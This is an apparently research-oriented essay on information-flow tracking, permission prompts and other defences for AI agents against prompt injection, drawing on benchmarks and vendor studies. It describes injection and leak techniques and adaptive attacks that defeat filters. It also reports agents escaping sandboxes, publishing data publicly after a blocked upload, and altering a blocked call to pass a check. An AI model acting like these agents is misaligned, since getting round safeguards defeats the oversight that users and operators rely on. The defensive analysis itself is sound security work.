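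*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on scanners that search source code for vulnerabilities. More than two thirds of the papers mentioned false alarms as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. These counts don't measure how bad each problem was, and the two complaints overlap, since a developer who can't understand a correct warning may well report it as false.

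### Five attacks in 10,000 tool calls

For agents, the main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, five of which are attacks, and a sound tracker flags all five along with 15% of the harmless calls. The number of false alarms is

0.15 × 9,995 ≈ 1,499,

so the user sees 1,504 alarms, of which one in 301 is real. Two different rates are involved here, and people often call both of them the false-alarm rate. The share of harmless calls that the tracker flags is 15%. The share of alarms that are false is 99.7%, and this is the figure to compare with Coverity's 30%.

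To stay within that 30%, the tracker could flag at most two of the 9,995 harmless calls. Google's 10% limit wouldn't allow any, since one false alarm in six alarms is 17%. Bug finders can meet such limits because code contains many bugs.

Even a much more precise check would exceed those limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and its fast first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. At 0.4%, this example would produce 40 false alarms, so about nine in ten blocks would be false even if the classifier caught all five attacks.

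The formula from the previous section makes this number of alarms look more manageable, but it assumes that a person checks the last alarm as carefully as the first. At 10 seconds per alarm, checking all 1,504 takes a little over four hours, or 50 minutes per attack. Many companies would spend that time to stop someone stealing their access keys.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

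The high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. In the example above, a user who read every prompt carefully would still approve 99.7% of them, because that share is harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are able to say no. But people reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

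For an experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected 6 that it had allowed.

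Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful to begin with. The low early rate is arguably more worrying, because about five in six testers approved the command before fatigue could build up.

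The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. Even if real users caught dangerous calls twice as often as the testers did, a user who reviewed all 1,504 alarms would still miss more than three of the five attacks. Although the tracker would be sound, it and the user together would stop only about 27% of attacks.

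Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice can do almost anything.

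Experienced users are more likely than new users to let an agent act without approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for the agent to go wrong instead of approving each step. Watching can plausibly catch mistakes that unfold slowly, but it doesn't help much against a single command that sends out a password, because the password has already been sent by the time the user notices. People who disliked the product may also have left before their 750th session, which could account for some of the difference.

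A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts without evaluating each command. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. If a similar measure removed 84% of the alarms in the example, all of them false, about 240 would remain. One in 48 would be real, six times the earlier share, but 98% would still be false.

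*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rejecting a bank's claim that a person approves every important action its agents take if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance", meaning inattentive approval. The idea is sensible, but the approval rate can't be the test, for the reason given above. A bank would need to plant occasional dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many its staff catch.

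### Whether replanning makes false alarms cheap

All of this evidence concerns people, but an agent can respond to a blocked call before a person does. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. Anthropic argues that a false alarm then requires only one retry. An agent doesn't get bored or annoyed after three bad reports. If it can handle most false alarms itself, the limits from Coverity and Google may not apply.

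Auto mode brings back manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A classifier with few false alarms would rarely trigger this. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make 5,000 harmless calls on average before reaching twenty blocks. At 15%, it would reach twenty after about 133 calls, and the user would go back to reading approval prompts.

Retrying after a block works less well with label checks than with classifiers, because a retry can succeed only if it changes something the check evaluates. A narrower command may pass a classifier, which evaluates the action, but a label check evaluates what the conversation has already read, and reading more can't relax a label. In the office example, the policy would block the message about Monday's meeting however the agent reworded it, so three blocks in a row would be the normal result.

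The AgentDojo results of Costa and colleagues fit this. Their agent could try something else after a block, but the checks still prevented it from completing most of its banking and Slack tasks. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably find more alternatives where they exist. Agents using APPA also completed far fewer tasks without its recovery plans. An agent's persistence after a block seems to help little unless the system provides another way to complete the task and the agent can find it.

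An agent that keeps retrying is also a security risk. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. The company has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and it warns that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The classifier in the tester experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If each new version of a command had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time.

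Rewording a message doesn't change its label, so for the flows a sound label check covers, an agent can't use rewording to get a leak past the check or to clear a false alarm on a harmless message. The agent can keep working despite a strict tracker's false alarms only if it can reach the same goal with different data or in a different place, for example by doing the risky read in a separate branch.

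A person still has to review whatever the agent can't resolve. If the agent found a permitted route for 90% of the false alarms in the example, about 150 would remain. That is far fewer to review than 1,499, but the five attacks would still be hidden among them. Retries also take time and add computing costs, and the user may turn the checks off because tasks take too long, even without ever seeing a prompt.

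### An experiment on when people give up

Nobody can settle this by comparing a bug finder from 2009 with a programming agent from 2026, since the rate, the cost per alarm, the timing and the reader all differ. The experiment would have to vary them separately. Developers who already use an agent for their own work could agree to be assigned at random to different versions of the same safeguard:

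| What varies | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless calls flagged | 0.5%, 5% or 15% |
| Who handles the block first | the user, or the agent with one chance to replan |
| What the alarm shows | only the command, or also the data that caused the block |

Every version would catch the same dangerous calls. Occasionally, the researchers would plant a dangerous request that can't run and record whether the user stops it. They would also record how many tasks get done and when people turn the safeguard off, which would take months rather than a single session. About 100 people per group, each seeing one planted request, would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 17% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards.

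The field data make it unlikely that people would give up at the same share of false alarms in every version. If they did, there would be a universal limit that a strict tracker would have to meet. The comparison between the groups at 15% is more interesting. If users whose agents replan keep the safeguard on and still catch the planted requests, a tracker could be quite imprecise and remain usable. But if they turn it off as often as the users who handle every block themselves, replanning will not make up for a poor tracker.

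## Whether exceptions to the rule destroy the guarantee

A user who approves a blocked call makes an exception to the rule, and so does a programmer who declassifies the result of a password check. Every usable system needs exceptions, so one objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the exceptions. The main theorem about endorsement in *The LLMbda Calculus* is that making untrusted data trusted can't leak a secret, as long as the operation changes only the trust part of a label. If a designer lets endorsement change the whole label, the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees anything.

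### Perl's taint mode

The scripting language Perl has a taint mode, which marks everything that comes from outside the program as tainted, including command-line arguments and file contents. The program stops with an error if it uses tainted data in a command that runs a shell or changes files. Since useful programs have to act on outside input, a programmer can clean the data by matching it against a pattern. Whatever the pattern captures counts as clean:

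```
$input =~ /(.*)/s;     # matches any text at all
$clean = $1;           # the same text, now clean
```

These two lines remove the mark without checking anything. If the input is `; rm -rf ~` and the program adds `$clean` to a shell command, the shell deletes the user's files. Perl's security documentation warns that such a pattern is insecure and that Perl doesn't check for it.

Perl's documentation recommends a pattern that accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and the @ sign. That keeps out shell commands, but it still accepts an attacker's email address. Perl has a single taint mark for all purposes, so it treats text that is safe in a command as safe as an email recipient too.

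Some data loses its mark without any pattern. Text used as a key in a lookup table comes out unmarked. When a program uses a tainted value to choose between two fixed strings, the result is also unmarked, which is an implicit flow of one bit.

According to the documentation, taint mode is meant to prevent "stupid mistakes" by programmers who trust their own code. This is a reasonable use, because forgetting to check the input causes an error and a reviewer can search the program for patterns. Taint mode gives little protection against someone who wants to remove the mark.

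### Letting owners release only their own data

Any line of a Perl program can remove the taint mark from any data. Myers and Liskov's decentralised label model limits who can make an exception. Its labels keep a separate policy for each owner, and only code that runs with an owner's authority can relax that owner's policy.

In their tax example, nobody may read the finished form until the software's maker releases it. With each policy written as owner: readers, the labels are:

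| Data | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's tax data | {Bob: Bob} |
| The maker's database | {Maker: Maker} |
| The form before release | {Bob: Bob; Maker: Maker} |
| The form after the maker releases it | {Bob: Bob} |

The maker's program removes the maker's policy so that Bob can read his form. It can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his tax data to the maker, even if its programmers wanted it to. If the maker releases data carelessly, it exposes only its own database.

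Information from repeated releases can still accumulate. Bob could submit many invented tax returns and work out parts of the database from the forms. Myers and Liskov suggest that the maker charge more for each form than the information in it is worth.

The model would change who has to approve an agent's message. In Microsoft's example, Priya's email previews sales figures that Marco isn't allowed to see, and Alex's agent asks Alex before replying to Marco. If Priya owned the policy on those figures, Alex's approval would not be enough.

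### What programmers released in Jif

Jif is a version of Java whose compiler enforces these labels. In 2005, Askarov and Sabelfeld published an online poker game written in Jif that needs no trusted dealer. It was the largest program in any such language at the time, and its main class released secret data in 14 places:

| What the program released | Places |
| --- | --- |
| Data that was never secret, such as the public half of a key | 2 |
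| Signatures and encrypted data | 8 |
| Whether drawing a card had succeeded | 1 |
| Keys and shuffles, so that players could check for cheating after the game | 3 |

A reviewer who trusts the compiler can concentrate on these 14 places, much as a reviewer of Rust code can concentrate on its `unsafe` blocks. But Jif could not enforce when a release happened, and revealing a key halfway through would have ruined the game. Askarov and Sabelfeld added a flag that the program sets when it reveals the keys. After that, any method that relies on the keys being secret stops with an error.

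They also found a way to leak data without any declassification. Jif relies on handwritten descriptions of Java's library functions, and its description of the array-copying function omitted that the function changes the destination array. The compiler therefore accepted programs that copied a secret array into a public one. An agent's tools need similar descriptions of what they read and change, so a wrong description can act as an unmarked exception.

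Researchers later used Jif to write a calendar, a messaging system and a shared library for managing users. The roughly 4,000 lines of code contained 39 deliberate exceptions (declassifications and endorsements). Of these, 26 controlled access to shared data such as the database, and 12 were part of the programs' intended function, such as telling a user that a password was wrong. Only one was needed because the compiler's analysis was imprecise. Imprecision could account for a larger share of exceptions elsewhere, since these were small programs by experts who arranged their code to suit the compiler. Still, they show that a system can need many exceptions even when its tracking is good.

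### Robust declassification

Knowing where a program releases data isn't enough if an attacker can influence what it releases. Take this line:

```
public := declassify(untrusted * secret)
```

Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives an example of a program that violates this property by multiplying a secret by an untrusted number and revealing the result. If the number is 0, the result reveals nothing about the secret, but an attacker who changes the number to 1 learns the whole secret.

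To state it precisely, let O(a, s) be what the attacker sees after making the changes a to a program whose secret is s. Declassification is robust if

O(a, s) = O(a, s′) implies O(b, s) = O(b, s′), for all changes a and b and all secrets s and s′.

In the example, *a* sets the untrusted number to 0 and *b* sets it to 1. The secrets 5 and 6 look the same under *a* but different under *b*, so the program fails.

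An ordinary password check fails too, because whoever types the guess chooses which fact about the password the program reveals. A designer can fix this formally by endorsing the guess first. But *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) notes that earlier definitions of robust declassification forbid endorsement. Its own definition allows some endorsements, but it doesn't apply to programs that endorse a value the attacker may have influenced and then declassify it.

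*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) adds the condition that secrets must not influence what a program endorses. Suppose a bidder in a sealed auction can't read a rival's bid but can submit "the rival's bid plus one". If the auction program endorses the resulting number as the bidder's own, the bidder wins by using a secret. The condition rules this out because the endorsed bid contains information that the bidder didn't have.

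The request "send my accountant whichever file this email asks for" is not robust when given to an agent, because the user approves the release but whoever wrote the email chooses the file. If the user names the file, the email can't change what the agent sends.

In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) propose describing a program's security by how much influence its exceptions give an attacker. This suits agents better than a strict pass-or-fail verdict because the possible exceptions differ greatly in how much influence they give.

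### Approving a call, endorsing a document, accepting an answer

Suppose an agent has read an untrusted email that asks for a payment, and the trust policy blocks the payment. An operator could allow exceptions of several kinds:

| Exception | What a hostile email can still choose | Effect on later calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user approves this payment | the account and amount, if the user doesn't notice | none |
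| The user endorses the whole email | anything the agent's tools and other policies allow | the agent treats the email's text as trusted |
| The planner accepts a yes-or-no answer about the email | one of two branches | they depend on the branch |

Endorsing the email is the most dangerous option. The user may have meant to trust only the account number, but the endorsement also covers a paragraph with instructions for the agent to forward next month's invoices to a stranger.

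An approval is narrower if the system ties it to one exact call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a release of sensitive data that is valid only for a particular agent, recipient, content and task, and only if the source versions and labels are unchanged. Sending the data uses up the release and leaves the source's label unchanged. The release also can't make untrusted data trusted, so approval to share data isn't approval to act on it. APPA's approvals also apply to one exact call.

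When a user confirms a value for a tool, *PerMIT* (2026) remembers that pair indefinitely, so the user doesn't have to confirm it again. Suppose the user confirms a payment of $20 to one account on Monday and $5,000 to another on Tuesday. If the system stores each account and amount separately, a payment of $5,000 to Monday's account would need no new confirmation. *PerMIT* acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't certify that later combinations are safe.

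### How much an attacker controls after n answers

The bits in restricted answers add up, as do the bits an agent leaks through its choice of tools. After n answers with k options each, an attacker could have steered the agent into any of kⁿ plans, which is n log₂ k bits of influence.

Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 plans, and twenty allow about a million. If each answer is a digit from 0 to 9, ten answers can spell out any ten-digit account number. A limit on each answer therefore doesn't limit the whole run, so an operator would need to limit the total. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a one-bit leak in CaMeL's interpreter that an attacker can repeat freely for the same reason.

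Even a single bit can be enough to do harm. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that it can send a planner down the branch an attacker wants. For example:

```
copied := ask_quarantined("Has all the data been copied?", status_page)
if copied = yes then delete(old_server)
```

An attacker who can edit the status page sets the answer to "yes", and the agent deletes the only copy of the data. The attacker has added no instruction, and both branches are part of a sensible plan.

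The number of bits limits how many plans the attacker can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is. If h(p) is the harm that plan p would do, the attacker can cause up to

max h(p), taken over the kⁿ plans.

The bit count still matters because it determines how many plans someone would have to check. An operator can review both branches that follow a single yes-or-no answer and decide that deleting a server requires better evidence than a web page provides, but nobody can review a million branches.

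### Checking a value against something the attacker can't change

Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, an agent that looks for better evidence itself. Their rule is that an untrusted value may affect only whether it passes a check, not what the check expects or how the check works.

Suppose a user asks the agent to install a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. Before the planner sees that name, the system gets an expected package name from a trusted source, such as the planner's own knowledge. An ordinary program then compares the two names. An attacker can make the comparison fail by changing the post but can't get a different package accepted. Asking a second model whether the name looks right would be weaker, because an attacker could use the post to try to persuade that model.

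SA-CUA was tested on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a value with a plausible substitute, such as a colleague's address with a lookalike. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded in 44% of the tasks with one model and 38% with another, while none succeeded against SA-CUA. With the first model, SA-CUA completed 51% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the unprotected agent. With the second, it completed 69%, compared with 60%.

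A substitute address has the same form as the correct one, so restricting the form of an answer shouldn't stop these attacks. The experiment doesn't show how often they succeed despite the restriction. No attack succeeded against a version of CaMeL that restricts answers this way, but that version completed only 19–30% of the tasks and may have failed before a substitute address could have any effect.

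SA-CUA also depends on choosing the right references. It accepts GitHub as an authority on software projects, although anyone can publish there, because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. On two sets of ordinary tasks without attacks, it completed 31–39% of the first and about 50% of the second, while the unprotected agent completed 58% and over 90%. Several of these tasks required the agent to act on information it had no way to verify.

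In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the agent's planner decides which values to endorse before the agent reads anything untrusted. An attacker therefore can't create a new exception, but may control the value that comes through an existing one. Two of 1,296 runs under attack failed, both on a task that required the agent to read a file and make a payment. Only three of the 16 tasks needed an endorsement, and they account for 243 of the runs, so a fairer measure of the risk from these exceptions is two failures in 243, which is still low.

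### FlowSeal's release check

Some systems use a language model to decide which releases are safe. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which protects private records that an agent uses. Ordinary code tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts everything it writes or shares. If the recipient isn't already approved or banned, a separate model compares the text with the protected records and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. This model doesn't receive the agent's conversation.

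Shim and colleagues prove that no private record reaches an unauthorised recipient "unless declassify(c, d) erroneously returns SAFE", where c is the text and d the recipient. The theorem doesn't limit how often the model makes that mistake, but it is useful because it confines the remaining risk to one component, which people can test.

The evaluation included attacks that make a disclosure look like ordinary work. In one, the attacker gives the agent a list of real and invented facts about a person and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves show which facts are true. The table gives the share of private items that leaked when the agent's only protection was detailed written instructions, and when it used FlowSeal.

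| Attack | Written instructions | FlowSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Correct a list of facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask in one channel, disclose in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal's leak rate was between 0% and 3.3% across the eight attacks tested. It completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. But when the data's owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the permitted disclosures went through, compared with 61–86% for the other defences tested. The agent often didn't ask for consent.

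The results depend heavily on the model's verdict. When a fixed answer of SAFE replaced it, 24.9% of the private items leaked in the shared-document attack. When the fixed answer was BLOCKED, the agent completed none of the harmless requests, because every recipient was unknown and nobody in the test responded to requests for consent.

When the answer was always BLOCKED, 1.3% of the items still leaked, although the theorem implies that none should have. Either some information got out by a route the interceptor didn't cover, or the model that counted the leaks made mistakes. An auditor would want to know which, because an uncovered route would be another weak point besides the release check.

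The measured error rates may also understate the risk from a determined attacker. In the list attack, 2.4% of runs leaked something. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 would have about a 52% chance of at least one leak. The new attacks targeted defences that rely on written instructions, and Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their tests. An injected instruction could make the agent add "this example is fictional" to a real diagnosis, and that sentence would be part of the checker's input too. Shim and colleagues also note that someone could split a private fact across several messages that each look harmless.

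### What an audit would have to show

An auditor would first need a complete list of the ways a label can become less restrictive. For each release in the poker game, Askarov and Sabelfeld recorded what the program released, on whose authority, where in the code and when. An agent creates many of its exceptions while it runs, so the list would have to cover the procedures that create them, as well as its tool descriptions and any sources it trusts by default.

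For each procedure, the auditor could vary the untrusted text while keeping everything else the same. Different text may cause a release to fail, but it shouldn't change what the agent releases or which value it accepts as trusted. The auditor would also have to add up the attacker's choices over a whole run, including any approvals the system remembers, and check that the worst plan those choices allow is acceptable.

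If a model or a person makes the decision, the audit needs an error rate measured against attackers who know how the check works. Showing with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than one attack in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent attacks without a miss. A log of approvals can't replace this measurement, because even a perfect log could consist of approvals like those of Anthropic's testers, most of whom let a dangerous command through. Zhang keeps such records separate from permissions, so a record can explain a decision but can't authorise anything.

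Some useful exceptions would fail this audit no matter how carefully someone designed them. Seip and colleagues give the example of an agent that must buy a laptop meeting a condition only the seller's listing can confirm. The seller therefore controls the answer. An operator can still limit the loss by capping the price or requiring a right of return.

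## How to measure what conservative tracking costs an agent

When Costa and colleagues turned on policy checks in the basic agent loop, task completion on AgentDojo fell from 84% to 42%. No one approved any calls in either set of runs, so a call that the checks blocked stayed blocked. With the checks off, the agent sent messages and moved money without approval.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair. Many real agents ask for permission before consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads files on its own but asks before making most other tool calls. The usual scores therefore compare a guarded agent that gets no human help with an unguarded agent whose requests have, in effect, all been approved.

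### Approval load and TCR@k

They propose two measures that count the approvals. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that need a person's approval. Over n tasks, with one run τᵢ for each,

approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes two without approval, one with a single approval and one with three, and it fails the fifth. Its approval load is 4, its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60%, and its TCR@3 is 80%. TCR@∞, which allows any number of approvals, is also 80%.

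A plain agent asks for approval before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels asks only when a call breaks the policy, because the labels have already shown that the other calls comply.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the plain agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks with no approvals and 62.5% with unlimited approvals. The basic loop with labels completed 35.5% with no approvals, 11 percentage points more than the plain agent under the same condition. Labels appear to reduce completion by 27 points in the usual comparison because it gives only the plain agent unlimited approvals.

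The right baseline depends on what the user would do without labels. The second comparison suits someone who would otherwise approve every consequential action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and the first comparison is more accurate for those users. They would get the 62.5% without any prompts, but they would risk an attack. A third group would use a classifier, which Kolluri and colleagues left out because it offers no guarantee.

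They also acknowledge that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. An organisation that requires approvals to catch the model's own mistakes or to satisfy a regulator would still need them.

### Prudentia and the ten-item to-do list

The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it may open a hidden variable even when doing so will block a later step. In Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner tracks the conversation's label. Before the planner opens a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

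It can also ask the user to endorse the data. Take an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action:

```
open(#email)                           -- conversation becomes untrusted
do item 1                              -- ask the user
...
do item 10                             -- ask the user (10 approvals)

open(#email, ask_endorsement = true)   -- ask the user once
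do items 1 to 10                       -- no further requests
```

If the agent asks about each call, the task counts as completed only from TCR@10 upwards. With the endorsement, it counts from TCR@1.

If m consequential calls follow the opening of a variable, asking about each call takes m approvals, while endorsing the variable takes one. The planner should therefore open the variable without endorsement when m is 0. In one AgentDojo run, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and then the email without asking for approval, because all it had left to do was answer the user.

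When m is 1, both options take one request, and approving the call is safer because the user sees exactly what will happen. The approval load doesn't reflect this difference because it counts endorsing a whole email and approving one payment as one request each.

Prudentia doesn't offer declassification in the same way, because whether private data may be released depends on where it is going. The user has to approve each call that would release it.

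All of this planning happens through instructions to the model, and the checks are the same as in FIDES. If the planner makes a poor choice, the user gets more requests or the task fails, but every call is still checked.

### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The table gives averages over five repetitions with o3-mini, under the same policies that Costa and colleagues used.

| Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ |
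| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Basic loop with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Labels alone reduced the approval load by a third, and hiding untrusted data reduced it further. Prudentia and FIDES had about the same approval load, given the variation between repetitions, but Prudentia finished more tasks without help.

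One approval per task raised the plain agent's score from 24.3% to 54.4%, 4.7 points below Prudentia's score with no approvals. AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the plain agent needed about 0.8 approvals per completed task, which few people would find tiring. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about long sessions, where reducing approvals would matter most.

The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without any approvals, about the same as the plain agent with unlimited approvals (72.3%), so the strict checks had almost no effect on task completion. With GPT-4o, an older model, Prudentia did worse than FIDES. It completed fewer tasks without approvals (42.5%, compared with 50.3% for FIDES) and had a higher approval load (23.8, compared with 7.8).

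FIDES's low load with GPT-4o also shows a weakness of the measure. The load covers only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing tasks that would have needed approval. FIDES, with unlimited approvals, completed 56.3% of the tasks, while the basic loop completed 72.2%. The load is therefore useful only alongside the completion rates.

Prudentia's planning uses more computation. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 4 to 10 times as much per task as the basic loop with labels, depending on the type of task. This was still only about 4 to 6 US cents per task, and Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce it.

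On the web-browsing benchmark WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the plain agent needed between 1 and 3.7 per task on average. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent with every model, because hidden injections couldn't divert its planner from the task. However, WASP is close to an ideal case for hiding data, because its only legitimate tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post.

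### The assumption that people approve correctly

These scores come from runs without attacks, and they assume that a person would approve every request in a successful run. The security comparison also assumes that a person would reject any consequential action that came from an injection. Under these assumptions, all the agents are equally safe, so the only measured benefit of labels is fewer approvals.

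Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If users behave similarly, the plain agent is much less safe than the comparison assumes. FIDES depends less on the user, since an injection in a variable that stays closed never reaches the planner. The assumption therefore probably understates the benefit of hiding data, but it overstates the safety of endorsement, because one careless endorsement can let through a series of harmful calls.

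The approval load also leaves out failed runs. In most of these, the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would soon notice and stop the agent. That is likely, but the user would have to deal with several requests first. With o3-mini, between 30% and 38% of the tasks failed even with unlimited approvals, so users could see considerably more requests than the approval load counts.

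### CaMeL in the SecureClaw comparison

Strict tracking appears to have larger drawbacks in other tests. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo alongside their own system and Progent, which restricts what each tool may do. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) | Attacks that succeeded (of 629) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 68 | 198 |
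| Progent | 59 | 24 |
| SecureClaw | 59 | 4 |
| CaMeL | 29 | 0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Ma and Schmid had to connect CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through an adapter, but this probably isn't the main reason for the low score, since Fan and colleagues also measured about 31% for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. The small model probably matters more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites a published score of 53.6% for CaMeL with GPT-4o, while the paper's own unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 83.0%.

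Scoring details can also change such results noticeably. SecureClaw gives its planner reference numbers in place of email addresses and similar data, and trusted code converts them back before the benchmark checks the answer. When Ma and Schmid turned this conversion off in a separate set of runs, completed tasks fell from 55 to 45, a drop one third the size of the gap between SecureClaw and CaMeL.

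The two systems also offer different protection. SecureClaw's planner reads a short summary of each tool result, which can include up to 512 characters of each text field. This makes planning easier but lets untrusted text and some private data reach the planner. The four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw used actions its policy allowed, such as a permitted type of action directed at a person the attacker had chosen. A fair comparison would have to count these gaps in protection as well as completed tasks. It would also report TCR@k, because a single completion rate doesn't show how many of CaMeL's 68 uncompleted tasks needed only one approval.

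### AGATE's denials in harmless work

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, describe a gate that records what an agent reads and blocks some calls that copy this material across a protected boundary. They ran it on 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and it blocked at least one call in 6 of them. There were eight blocked calls in total:

- five reused file contents for a legitimate purpose;
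- one matched a data-flow rule that the operator had set;
- two involved files that the gate confused with others of the same name.

The rule caused the first six blocks, since the gate had correctly detected the copied material in those cases. Better tracking would have prevented only the last two.

An agent may find another way to finish a task after a call is blocked, so a blocked call doesn't always mean a failed task. Zhang and colleagues point this out, and they did not measure how many of the 11 tasks the agents completed. The sample is also very small. Even if it were a random selection of office work, 6 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 83%.

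AGATE is also weak evidence about conservative tracking, because it matches copied text and can miss text that the agent has reworded. In one test, it blocked a call to permanently delete emails, but the agent changed the call's parameters and got past the check. A conservative merge would have caught the changed call but probably would have blocked more harmless calls.

Counting blocked calls can understate how much a strict policy disrupts an agent's work. In another of their experiments, with 12 scenarios that contained attacks, AGATE blocked 28 calls when the operator had permitted all 22 tools but only 19 when the operator had permitted none, perhaps because the agents gave up earlier.

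### What AgentDojo can and can't measure

AgentDojo is also poorly suited to measuring a defence's benefit, which is partly why Kravchenko and colleagues didn't use it to test APPA. Current models resist its attacks without a defence, so adding one can't improve the result, and every false alarm counts as a loss with no security gain to offset it.

This shows that AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer separate good defences from useless ones on new models, but those models may still be vulnerable to new attacks written for them. In an AgentThreatBench test with a prompt that encouraged agents to follow instructions in documents, attacks succeeded in 40–69% of runs without enforcement, depending on the model and setup. The prompt made the attacks easier, so these figures don't predict a real attacker's success rate, but they show that the same models can still be manipulated.

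Bhagwatkar and colleagues used AgentDojo's Slack tasks to test an adaptive attacker against two defences that remove injections from tool results. They began with the benchmark's own attacks. If those failed, they disguised the injection as harmless technical information. In the last stage, a language model given information about how the defence worked rewrote the attack up to ten times, using each failure to guide the next rewrite.

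| Defence | Benchmark's attacks | After adding disguises | After adding rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

Sanitizer, their own defence, had stopped every fixed attack in their earlier AgentDojo tests, but a persistent attacker had a 30% success rate against it. Rewording an attack shouldn't help against a sound label check, which ignores the wording, so tests with fixed attacks don't measure the main advantage of strict tracking over filters. These experiments used older models and don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed against a current one.

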